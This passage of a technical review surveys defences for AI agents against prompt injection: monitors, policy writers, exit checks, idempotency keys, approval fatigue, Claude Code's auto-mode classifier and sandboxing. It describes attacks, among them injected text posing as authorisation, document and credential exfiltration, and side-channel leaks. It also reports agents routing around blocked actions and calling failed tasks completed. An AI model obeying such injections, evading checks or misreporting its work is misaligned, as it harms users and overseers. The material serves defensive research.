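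APPA checks each tool call before and after it runs. Before the call, it considers the data the tool is expected to read as well as the data already in the context. After the call, it checks what the tool returned before the result enters the context. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only the data already in the context would allow this call and detect the ledger only after it had been emailed.

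No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with three models. The runs reused 44 task designs, however, and if each design counts as one trial, the result is consistent with attacks working on up to 6.6% of similar designs. The agents completed between 64% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test. On a set of office workflows, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system but only 35% without the list of remedies. APPA did far better than two versions of FIDES on these workflows, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and omitted several of the rules that the test checked.

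Agents that work in teams also have to decide whether to trust each other's messages. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They added a cryptographic signature to every message, along with a record of which agents had contributed to it. The success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. Attacks through tool results still succeeded 43% of the time, because the text that an agent reads from outside carries no such signature.

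The 2.8% may be optimistic because a hijacked agent can still sign its messages, and because Paul and Nandy used 50 prepared texts for each type of attack, on models from 2024. When they added filters between the agents, separate tool permissions for each agent and a detector for unusual messages, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from attacks not adapted to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, tested Progent with an attack on its weakest part, the model that writes the policy. The injected text described the harmful action as necessary and already authorised, which was meant to make the model add a rule allowing it. Both the agent and the policy writer ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three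 AgentDojo environments and ran the whole experiment three times.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the result may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. They didn't try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. The latter are probably the more serious threat to Progent, because its check wouldn't block them. Shi and colleagues had tried other adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

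The office result reflects the agent's behavior more than Progent's. In one run, the agent read a calendar entry containing an injection, ignored the injection, and correctly reported three appointments. The averages therefore depend entirely on the banking and Slack results.

Progent reduced the share of tasks the small model completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had found little or no loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so Progent may work less well than the original results suggest for a developer who wants to run everything on a small, cheap model.

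### Harder tasks

Larger models also perform poorly under these defences when tasks are less predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The tasks average about seven steps, with 33 tools available, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

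The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The defence in *DRIFT* (2025) starts with a plan and a set of rules, but a second check can approve departures from them.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
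| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL commits to a program before seeing anything, and because of this it completed no tasks with any of the four main models, so its perfect security score has no value here. Progent did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25.0%. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer had trouble granting the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes built up until the monitor blocked nearly everything useful.

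The test may be somewhat harsh on these systems. Because agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, the researchers told them to finish without it, but CaMeL relies on the user to approve actions that its policy would otherwise refuse. Some of the same researchers built DRIFT, the best of the rule-based systems in the table. Still, CaMeL's results on ReplanInject support the same conclusion, and even DRIFT lost nearly half of the tasks. For open-ended work, a resistant model such as Meta-SecAlign currently preserves far more usefulness than strict rules do, but it lets more attacks through.

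### What the monitor can't check

A monitor enforces the labels it is given, even if they are wrong. Pasted text, for example, normally counts as the user's own even when someone else wrote it. A message from a colleague's account may come from someone who has stolen the password. Developers can also forget to label data. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. APPA labels such data "unknown" and blocks a sensitive call that depends on it unless an approved program can supply a label. This is safer, but it will interrupt more legitimate work while the labels are incomplete.

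Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an assistant visits a public website only if a private file mentions a merger. The request contains nothing secret, so the reader rule allows it, but the site's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. To prevent them, it would essentially have to forbid every call that outsiders can observe after the agent has read anything private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one using an error that the attacker could trigger. Each leak may reveal very little, but an attacker who can repeat it many times may learn more.

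Permission rules and data labels don't stop false content if the action itself is permitted. In FIDES, a hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the assistant will send that summary to the right person. Progent's rules likewise can't stop a seller from persuading a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. On ASB, the attack success rate against Progent was zero with hand-written rules and 3.9% with rules written by a model, but the people who wrote the rules by hand knew which tools to trust. The rules also have to change when the application does. *Agenra* points out that a revision must keep every declared workflow working, including those that nobody has tested, because agents choose their calls as they go. A revision may break a task that used to work, or allow too much without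 anyone noticing until an attack.

### Use in products

There is little public evidence that companies use these systems in production. Microsoft released FIDES to developers in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The release makes FIDES easier to adopt but doesn't show how well it works for real users. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes most agents in production as relying on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. Mandl and colleagues describe OpenAPPA, the open-source version of APPA, as a preview that invites comments.

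Microsoft (2025) uses narrower rules that block known methods of sending data out, alongside limits on data access and requests for the user's consent, to defend against indirect injection. Such blocking is deterministic and needs few resources, but it covers only methods that someone has thought of. EchoLeak evaded one such rule, a link filter.

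## Checks, retries and records that contain variable output

A rule that allows the assistant to email John Doe allows any wording and doesn't prevent the email from being sent twice. It also doesn't check whether the schedule is complete or whether an earlier attempt has already reached him. Both can change from run to run. A company that rents its model from a provider can't make every run identical, but it can check each result before anything depends on it.

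### Where runs may differ

Mandl and colleagues divide a step that uses a model into three parts. The step begins from a fixed state, such as today's calendar and the user's request. The model may then proceed in any way, and everything it produces counts as a draft. An exit check compares the draft with conditions that the developer set before the run, and only a draft that passes can become the starting point for the next step.

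The check considers only the properties that later steps use. If r(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results y and y′ are equivalent when

r(y) = r(y′)

For the schedule email, r might include the recipient and the time and title of each appointment, but not the greeting. An email that leaves out the 3 p.m. meeting is then not equivalent to one that includes it.

In an example from Mandl and colleagues, a coding agent has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers (IBANs). It must meet seven exit conditions, including passing the existing tests, adding no unapproved software library, and leaving the tests used to check its work unedited. In one run, the agent writes the check itself and passes. In another, it relies on an unapproved library and fails, even though its code may work. In a third, it passes with code that is structured differently but has the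 same relevant properties as the code from the first run, so the two results are equivalent.

Two results can both pass the exit check and still differ in ways that matter. For example, if neither the requirement nor the tests mention account numbers typed in lower case, one program might accept them and another reject them. Someone has to notice the gap and add a condition. Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the right properties, and they haven't yet tested their model on real projects.

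*A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes the boundary as a contract with four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject signal. In the mail assistant, the model would propose an email, code would verify it, and the software would then either send or reject it. Mandl and colleagues place the check before any effect that later steps rely on or that nobody can reverse. The assistant could therefore search the mailbox and rewrite its draft ten times without a check, but it would need one before `send_message` runs.

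The facts may change while the model is working. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software rereads the current state before it commits and rejects a proposal that relies on outdated information. For example, if a client cancels the 3 p.m. meeting while the model is writing an email about it, the software rejects the email and has the model write another draft.

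### Restricting the form of the output

Exit checks are easier to write if the output has a predictable form. Constrained decoding enforces a form while the model is writing. At each position, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest. If V is the set of valid tokens, token i in V gets the new probability

pᵢ / Σ pⱼ (sum over all j in V)

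Suppose a field may contain only "accept" or "decline", and each is a single token. If the model gives them probabilities of 30% and 10%, excluding all other tokens raises these to 75% and 25%. The answer is then always valid, but it can still differ between runs.

Schema validation checks the finished output, and the software can prompt the model again if a field is missing or has the wrong type. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which constraining the output to a programming language's grammar removed 96% of syntax errors. Another method, which also enforced the types of values, cut compilation errors by more than half.

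Neither technique can detect a value that is valid but false. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of an insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in a form, and ordinary code makes the decision. If the form contains an impossible blood sugar value, the code sends the case to a person. But if the model wrongly records a diabetes diagnosis, the form is still valid and the code approves the drug.

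### Fixed workflows and code written once

Developers can also use ordinary code, instead of the model, to choose the steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes an agent that has to read several web pages and write a report. When the model controls the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A loop in ordinary code visits every page exactly once and calls the model only for work such as summarising. Agent Script, Salesforce's language for building agents, makes this division explicit. Developers write some instructions as conditions and sequences of actions that run without the model, and others as prompts that the model interprets.

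Trooskens and colleagues study Compiled AI, an approach in which a model writes the code for a workflow once, before anyone uses it. The software then checks the code for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it on test data and compares the output with known answers. If the code fails, the model writes a new version. Once a version passes, it runs without the model. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model instead writes a new program for each request, so the program can vary from one day to the next.

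Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its arguments. The compiled code completed 384 of them. The other 16 failed during compilation, before the code went into use. Repeated runs of the compiled code always gave the same output, compared with 95% reproducibility for direct calls to Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while each direct call took 552, so the code saved tokens overall after about 17 uses. A morning schedule would reach that point in under three weeks if it used similar numbers of tokens.

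Code that used fixed text patterns instead of a model extracted only 20.3% of the key fields correctly from 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans. When the compiled code called the model to extract each field, it got 80.0% right, the same as asking the model directly, and did better on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%). Those calls bring non-determinism back only into the extracted values, and the order of the steps stays fixed.

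The same actions can have different results if the environment changes. *PreAct* (2026) reports that a stored program involving Chrome's browsing history reached the required result in three of five runs. The program performed the same actions each time, but the browser didn't always start in the same state.

### Agreement between several runs

When a wrong result would have serious consequences, Mandl and colleagues suggest comparing several runs. If each of three runs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 97.2% of the time. Comparing runs helps less if the model repeats its mistakes. If it always fails on 5% of tasks and makes the rest of its errors at random, a single run is still right 90% of the time on average, but at least two of three are right only about 94% of the time.

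For the schedule email, the software would have to compare recipients and appointments, because the texts would rarely match word for word. It would have to make the comparison before any run sent an email.

### Dhage's experiment on reproducible runs

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured which constraints made repeated runs identical. Two open models each calculated expected losses on 12 loans and classified 10 clauses of a contract. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order. Dhage ran each combination of task, model and constraints 100 times and counted the runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common one. The trace included a plan the model wrote before starting.

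The first set of constraints fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, validated each tool's output and limited the number of retries. The second set also required the model to list each step with its tool in a structured plan, which the software checked before any tool ran.

| Task and model | No constraints | First set | With structured plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
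| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first set made the contract runs less reproducible with both models. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. In successful runs, the tools, steps and final outputs were already nearly identical, but a plan that said "load_document" didn't match one that said "Load Document".

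The structured plan removed this difference partly by definition, because once a plan passed the check, the software recorded its own standard version in the trace instead of the model's wording. The two remaining mismatches for Qwen were runs in which the model failed to call a tool. The jump to 100% is therefore weak evidence that the agents behaved more reliably. They had already completed 97% to 100% of their tasks correctly without the structured plan, and most of the traces that failed to match without it were probably equivalent by Mandl and colleagues' definition.

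Runs with the full set of constraints used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than runs with none. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, perhaps because the software rejected more of its plans. Both tasks had only one correct order of steps, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that has to decide what to do next from what it reads.

### An email that goes out twice

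A retry can turn harmless variation into a visible mistake. Suppose the assistant calls `send_message` to send John the schedule. The mail service sends it, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the model receives only a timeout error. The model writes the email again with a different greeting and one appointment missing, and sends it. John now has two conflicting schedules. A filter that blocks exact copies wouldn't have stopped the second email, because its text was different.

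The assistant could check the Sent folder before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well such checks work in 25,930 simulated runs, with nine models and six services, including mail. If the first request had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But if the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%, because the model received no error and had no reason to check.

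Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. The assistant can't tell a lost email from a slow one until the slow one arrives. If it eventually sends a second email when the first is lost, it will also send one when the first is merely slow, provided the delay is long enough. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking executed the request exactly once in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

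An idempotency key avoids the need to guess. It is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. For the schedule, it would work as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the software creates a key for this task, such as `schedule-john-5-december`, and saves it.
2. The mail service receives the email with the key, sends it and stores the key with the result.
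3. The confirmation is lost, and the model writes a new version.
4. The software attaches the saved key to the new version.
5. The mail service finds the key in its records and doesn't send another email.

The service may return the original confirmation or, as in Li's tests, reject a repeated key sent with different contents. Either way, John gets one email. The key also prevents a duplicate if the first request is slow, because the service carries out whichever request arrives first and ignores the other.

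The key has to identify the intended action, not the text of the email. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and the approximate time. That works for an exact repeat within the same period, but a reworded email would get a new key, and the mail service would treat it as a new message. Li therefore recommends that the software keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry.

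When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs without further help, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry.

A key works only if the receiving service supports it. The mail service in Li's standard set-up did not, and without that support no software on the assistant's side can guarantee that an email arrives exactly once. The safest response to an unclear result is to stop and tell the user, but the agents seldom did so. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Automatic retries by the surrounding software lowered the share of runs with exactly one execution from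 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem.

The assistant can reverse some mistakes with a second action, which is called compensation. For example, it can delete a duplicate calendar entry or refund a second payment. Li still counts a refunded payment as a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice for a while. An email can't be reversed once John has read it. The assistant can send a correction, but by then he may have relied on the incomplete schedule and missed a meeting. Actions like this therefore have to be checked before they are carried out.

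### Recording and replaying a run

To investigate the duplicate email, a developer needs more than the assistant's final report. Mandl and colleagues recommend saving the starting state, every step, the results of the exit check and the accepted result, together with the prompt, model version, settings and permissions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team whose users complained that an agent system missed easy-to-find information. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it began recording traces in the live product.

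A developer can replay the incident by feeding the saved model outputs and tool results back into the software, with the model and the live tools disconnected. The replay would reproduce the timeout and the second call without sending John a third email.

The model can produce a different result each time it continues from the saved context, so developers need many runs to estimate how likely a mistake is to happen again. A new model version or prompt can also change the result, which Srinivasan calls "replay divergence". Developers need to keep the original outputs because they can't count on generating them again.

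Running the saved tool calls against live services tests only whether that sequence still works. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives the example of a plan to download a report and email it. The plan fails if an administrator disables downloads, although the agent could still complete the task by sharing a link.

To investigate a suspected prompt injection, a developer needs a record of the hostile text exactly as the model received it, because the attacker may have since changed the web page it came from. If the application reads email, its records also contain private messages, so they need as much protection as the mailbox.

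### Testing what the agent does

Ordinary software tests compare one output with one expected answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that this method doesn't suit agents, because several responses may be correct. It proposes checking properties of the trace over repeated runs. Yagubyan likewise advises testers to check tool calls, and compares testing a reply's wording to testing a program by its log messages instead of its return values.

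A test of the schedule task could run the assistant 100 times with a simulated mail service. Each run would pass if the assistant sent exactly one email, addressed it to John, included every appointment and made no other changes. The greeting could vary, and an extra mailbox search would be acceptable.

Testers also have to decide how many failures to tolerate. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a test that requires 20 successes in a row will fail about 18% of the time even when nothing has changed. It makes more sense to set a minimum success rate for minor faults, such as a missing appointment title, and to investigate every email that goes to the wrong person.

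The simulated service should sometimes lose a confirmation or respond late, since the duplicate email would never appear in a test with perfect connections. The test should also record every action that took effect, because the final state alone wouldn't show a double payment that the agent later refunded. Such testing still seems rare. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience or similar requirements.

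### Consistent behaviour and security

All of these measures can work as intended while an attack succeeds. For example, a false appointment from a stranger's invitation can get past them, just as it can get past fixed plans and permission rules. The assistant includes the appointment in every run, so three runs agree. The email has the right format and recipient, and the idempotency key ensures that John receives it only once. A replay reproduces the same email, including the false appointment.

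The same applies to the payment program. Checking an IBAN's format can detect a mistyped account number, but an attacker's real account number will pass. An exit check can stop this attack only by comparing the number with information the attacker can't change, such as the account details the company already holds for the supplier. Permission rules determine whether the agent may make the payment at all.

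Compiled code has the same weakness as other fixed plans. Text in an invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can change the account number that a model extracts.

Mandl and colleagues apply stricter checks when a result is harder to verify or its effects are harder to reverse. Software can automatically accept a change that is easy to verify and reverse. A schedule email that includes strangers' invitations may be hard to verify and hard to reverse. For such cases, they recommend human approval or not using a model at run time.

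## Human approval, automatic approval and sandboxes

A person can judge an action only if the approval request shows what matters about it. If the mail assistant asks before sending the schedule, the user can read the address and the text but can't tell from the request that one of the appointments came from a stranger's invitation.

Requests from programming agents are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests like this played a part in 31 of the reports. Checking the finished work doesn't solve this problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the commands an agent ran and the secrets it read may never appear in the code that a developer reviews.

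If user approval is an agent's only safeguard, nothing stops a harmful action once the user approves it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal, so even a user who refuses the action may soon get a different request with much the same effect.

### How closely people check

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Careful users could also produce rates this high. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though perhaps only because they preferred another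 approach.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful.

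If fatigue caused that decline, asking more often can make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, five of which are dangerous and evenly spread. If the software asks the user to approve all 500, and the user refuses dangerous actions at the rates in the study, the user stops about 0.3 of the five on average. If the software asks about only 20, including four of the dangerous ones, the user stops about 0.7. Both approaches let most of the dangerous actions through.

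The software then has to pick the right 20, and people don't fully agree on which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had reviewers label 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.52, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% of the actions if reviewers would agree on half by chance.

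Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the agent had acted with automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

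Experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Approving actions automatically and interrupting when needed can work for code, where a developer can undo a bad edit, but not for an email that has already been sent. An attacker might also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

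### A classifier in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approval decisions to a classifier, which allows or blocks each action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, it has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

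The classifier reviews only some actions. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set to allow or block particular actions. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

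According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the tool results and the agent's own explanations. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. However, the remaining input doesn't show where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. A similar classifier for the mail assistant couldn't distinguish an address from John's last email from one in a stranger's invitation. Anthropic's prompt injection probes do check the tool results, and they add a warning to the agent's context if they find a likely attack.

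The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and may let the action through. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
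|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Many instructions to a mail assistant, such as "deal with my inbox", are at least as ambiguous.

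When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In automated runs with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier gives no verdict, for instance because its output is unreadable. These failures are fairly safe, but a mistaken approval is dangerous because the action then runs without the user seeing a request.

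Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed it". The classifier reads these limits from the conversation history each time, so it can lose one when the software shortens a long history. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Auto mode's test results

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. Both the testers and auto mode missed the remaining 110. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but stresses that 11% of the commands still got through.

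Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

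The analysis covered only flagged sessions, so these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people who chose it may have worked differently than other users or on different projects. The controlled study is better evidence that the classifier itself makes a difference, because it compared decisions on the same commands.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again on other attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one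 had caught.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested the complete agent with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. By the rule of three, zero successes in 720 attempts per model is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt. If each scenario counts as one trial, the attacks could work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

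This test reveals little about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With the checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, not against auto mode.

On the same scenarios, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex, the company's programming agent, had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. The browser tools came from Trajectory Labs, so the test left out any protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

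Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. That seems right for people who approve requests by habit, but the results don't show that auto mode's classifier is better than someone who reads each request carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that such a user would arguably lose some safety by switching to auto mode, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

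### A targeted attack and Anthropic's reply

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs in a small sample. His attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios behind the Trajectory Labs result, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic did not treat the report as a vulnerability. By Crosley's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary was operating-system isolation together with limits on outgoing network traffic. In May, Anthropic's engineers had similarly called auto mode one layer of defence "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

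Crosley considers the reply honest, whereas Rehberger found it hard to reconcile with the publicity for a success rate of zero. Rehberger's objection has some force because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode is on by default but its built-in sandbox is off. A developer who accepts both defaults on their own computer gets the classifier without the boundary that is supposed to surround it. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in isolation, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

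### File and network isolation

File isolation limits which files a program can read or change, and network isolation limits which addresses it can contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces both while a command runs, so the sandbox, unlike the classifier, doesn't need to predict what the command will do. If a harmless-looking script tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the change.

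By default, commands in the sandbox can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders that the user has added. Even there, they can't change the files that control Claude Code's permissions. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks the name of each site against a list of permitted websites. The list starts empty.

Each kind of isolation depends on the other. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys. Without file isolation, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and reach the network through it. Isolation also reduces approval fatigue, because users don't have to approve commands that can do little harm. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut approval requests by 84%.

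However, the default settings leave several gaps. Commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try to run it outside, and in auto mode the classifier decides whether it can. Developers can close all of these gaps in the settings, but more commands will then fail.

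The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools and the connectors that run on the user's machine work outside it, under the ordinary permission rules. A local mail connector could therefore send a message even if the sandbox blocked every website. Developers can instead put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer inside the real one.

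### What isolation leaves open

Even complete isolation only limits the damage to what the agent can still reach. A hijacked agent can delete or corrupt the project it is working on, although a backup or version history may make that reversible. It can also misuse any service or account its job requires. The mail assistant needs access to the mail service to send John Doe a schedule, but the same access lets it send a confidential thread to a stranger. Network isolation checks the address of the service, not the recipient of the email, so the assistant still needs a permission rule for `send_message`.

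Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Its network rules permitted Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was permitted. Anthropic's engineers concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything the service there can do. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

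Isolation can stop an attack that a classifier would probably allow. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to run. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checking it against the user's wishes would have revealed nothing unusual. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

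Isolation can also hide an agent from the people supposed to monitor it. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Codex and other agents

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's computer normally runs commands in a sandbox without network access. It asks for approval when it needs to leave the sandbox or a connector would change something. The user can pass these requests to an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

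| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands on the user's computer | Off by default | On by default |
| Who reviews risky actions by default | The classifier, in interactive sessions | The user |
| What the automatic reviewer checks | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |

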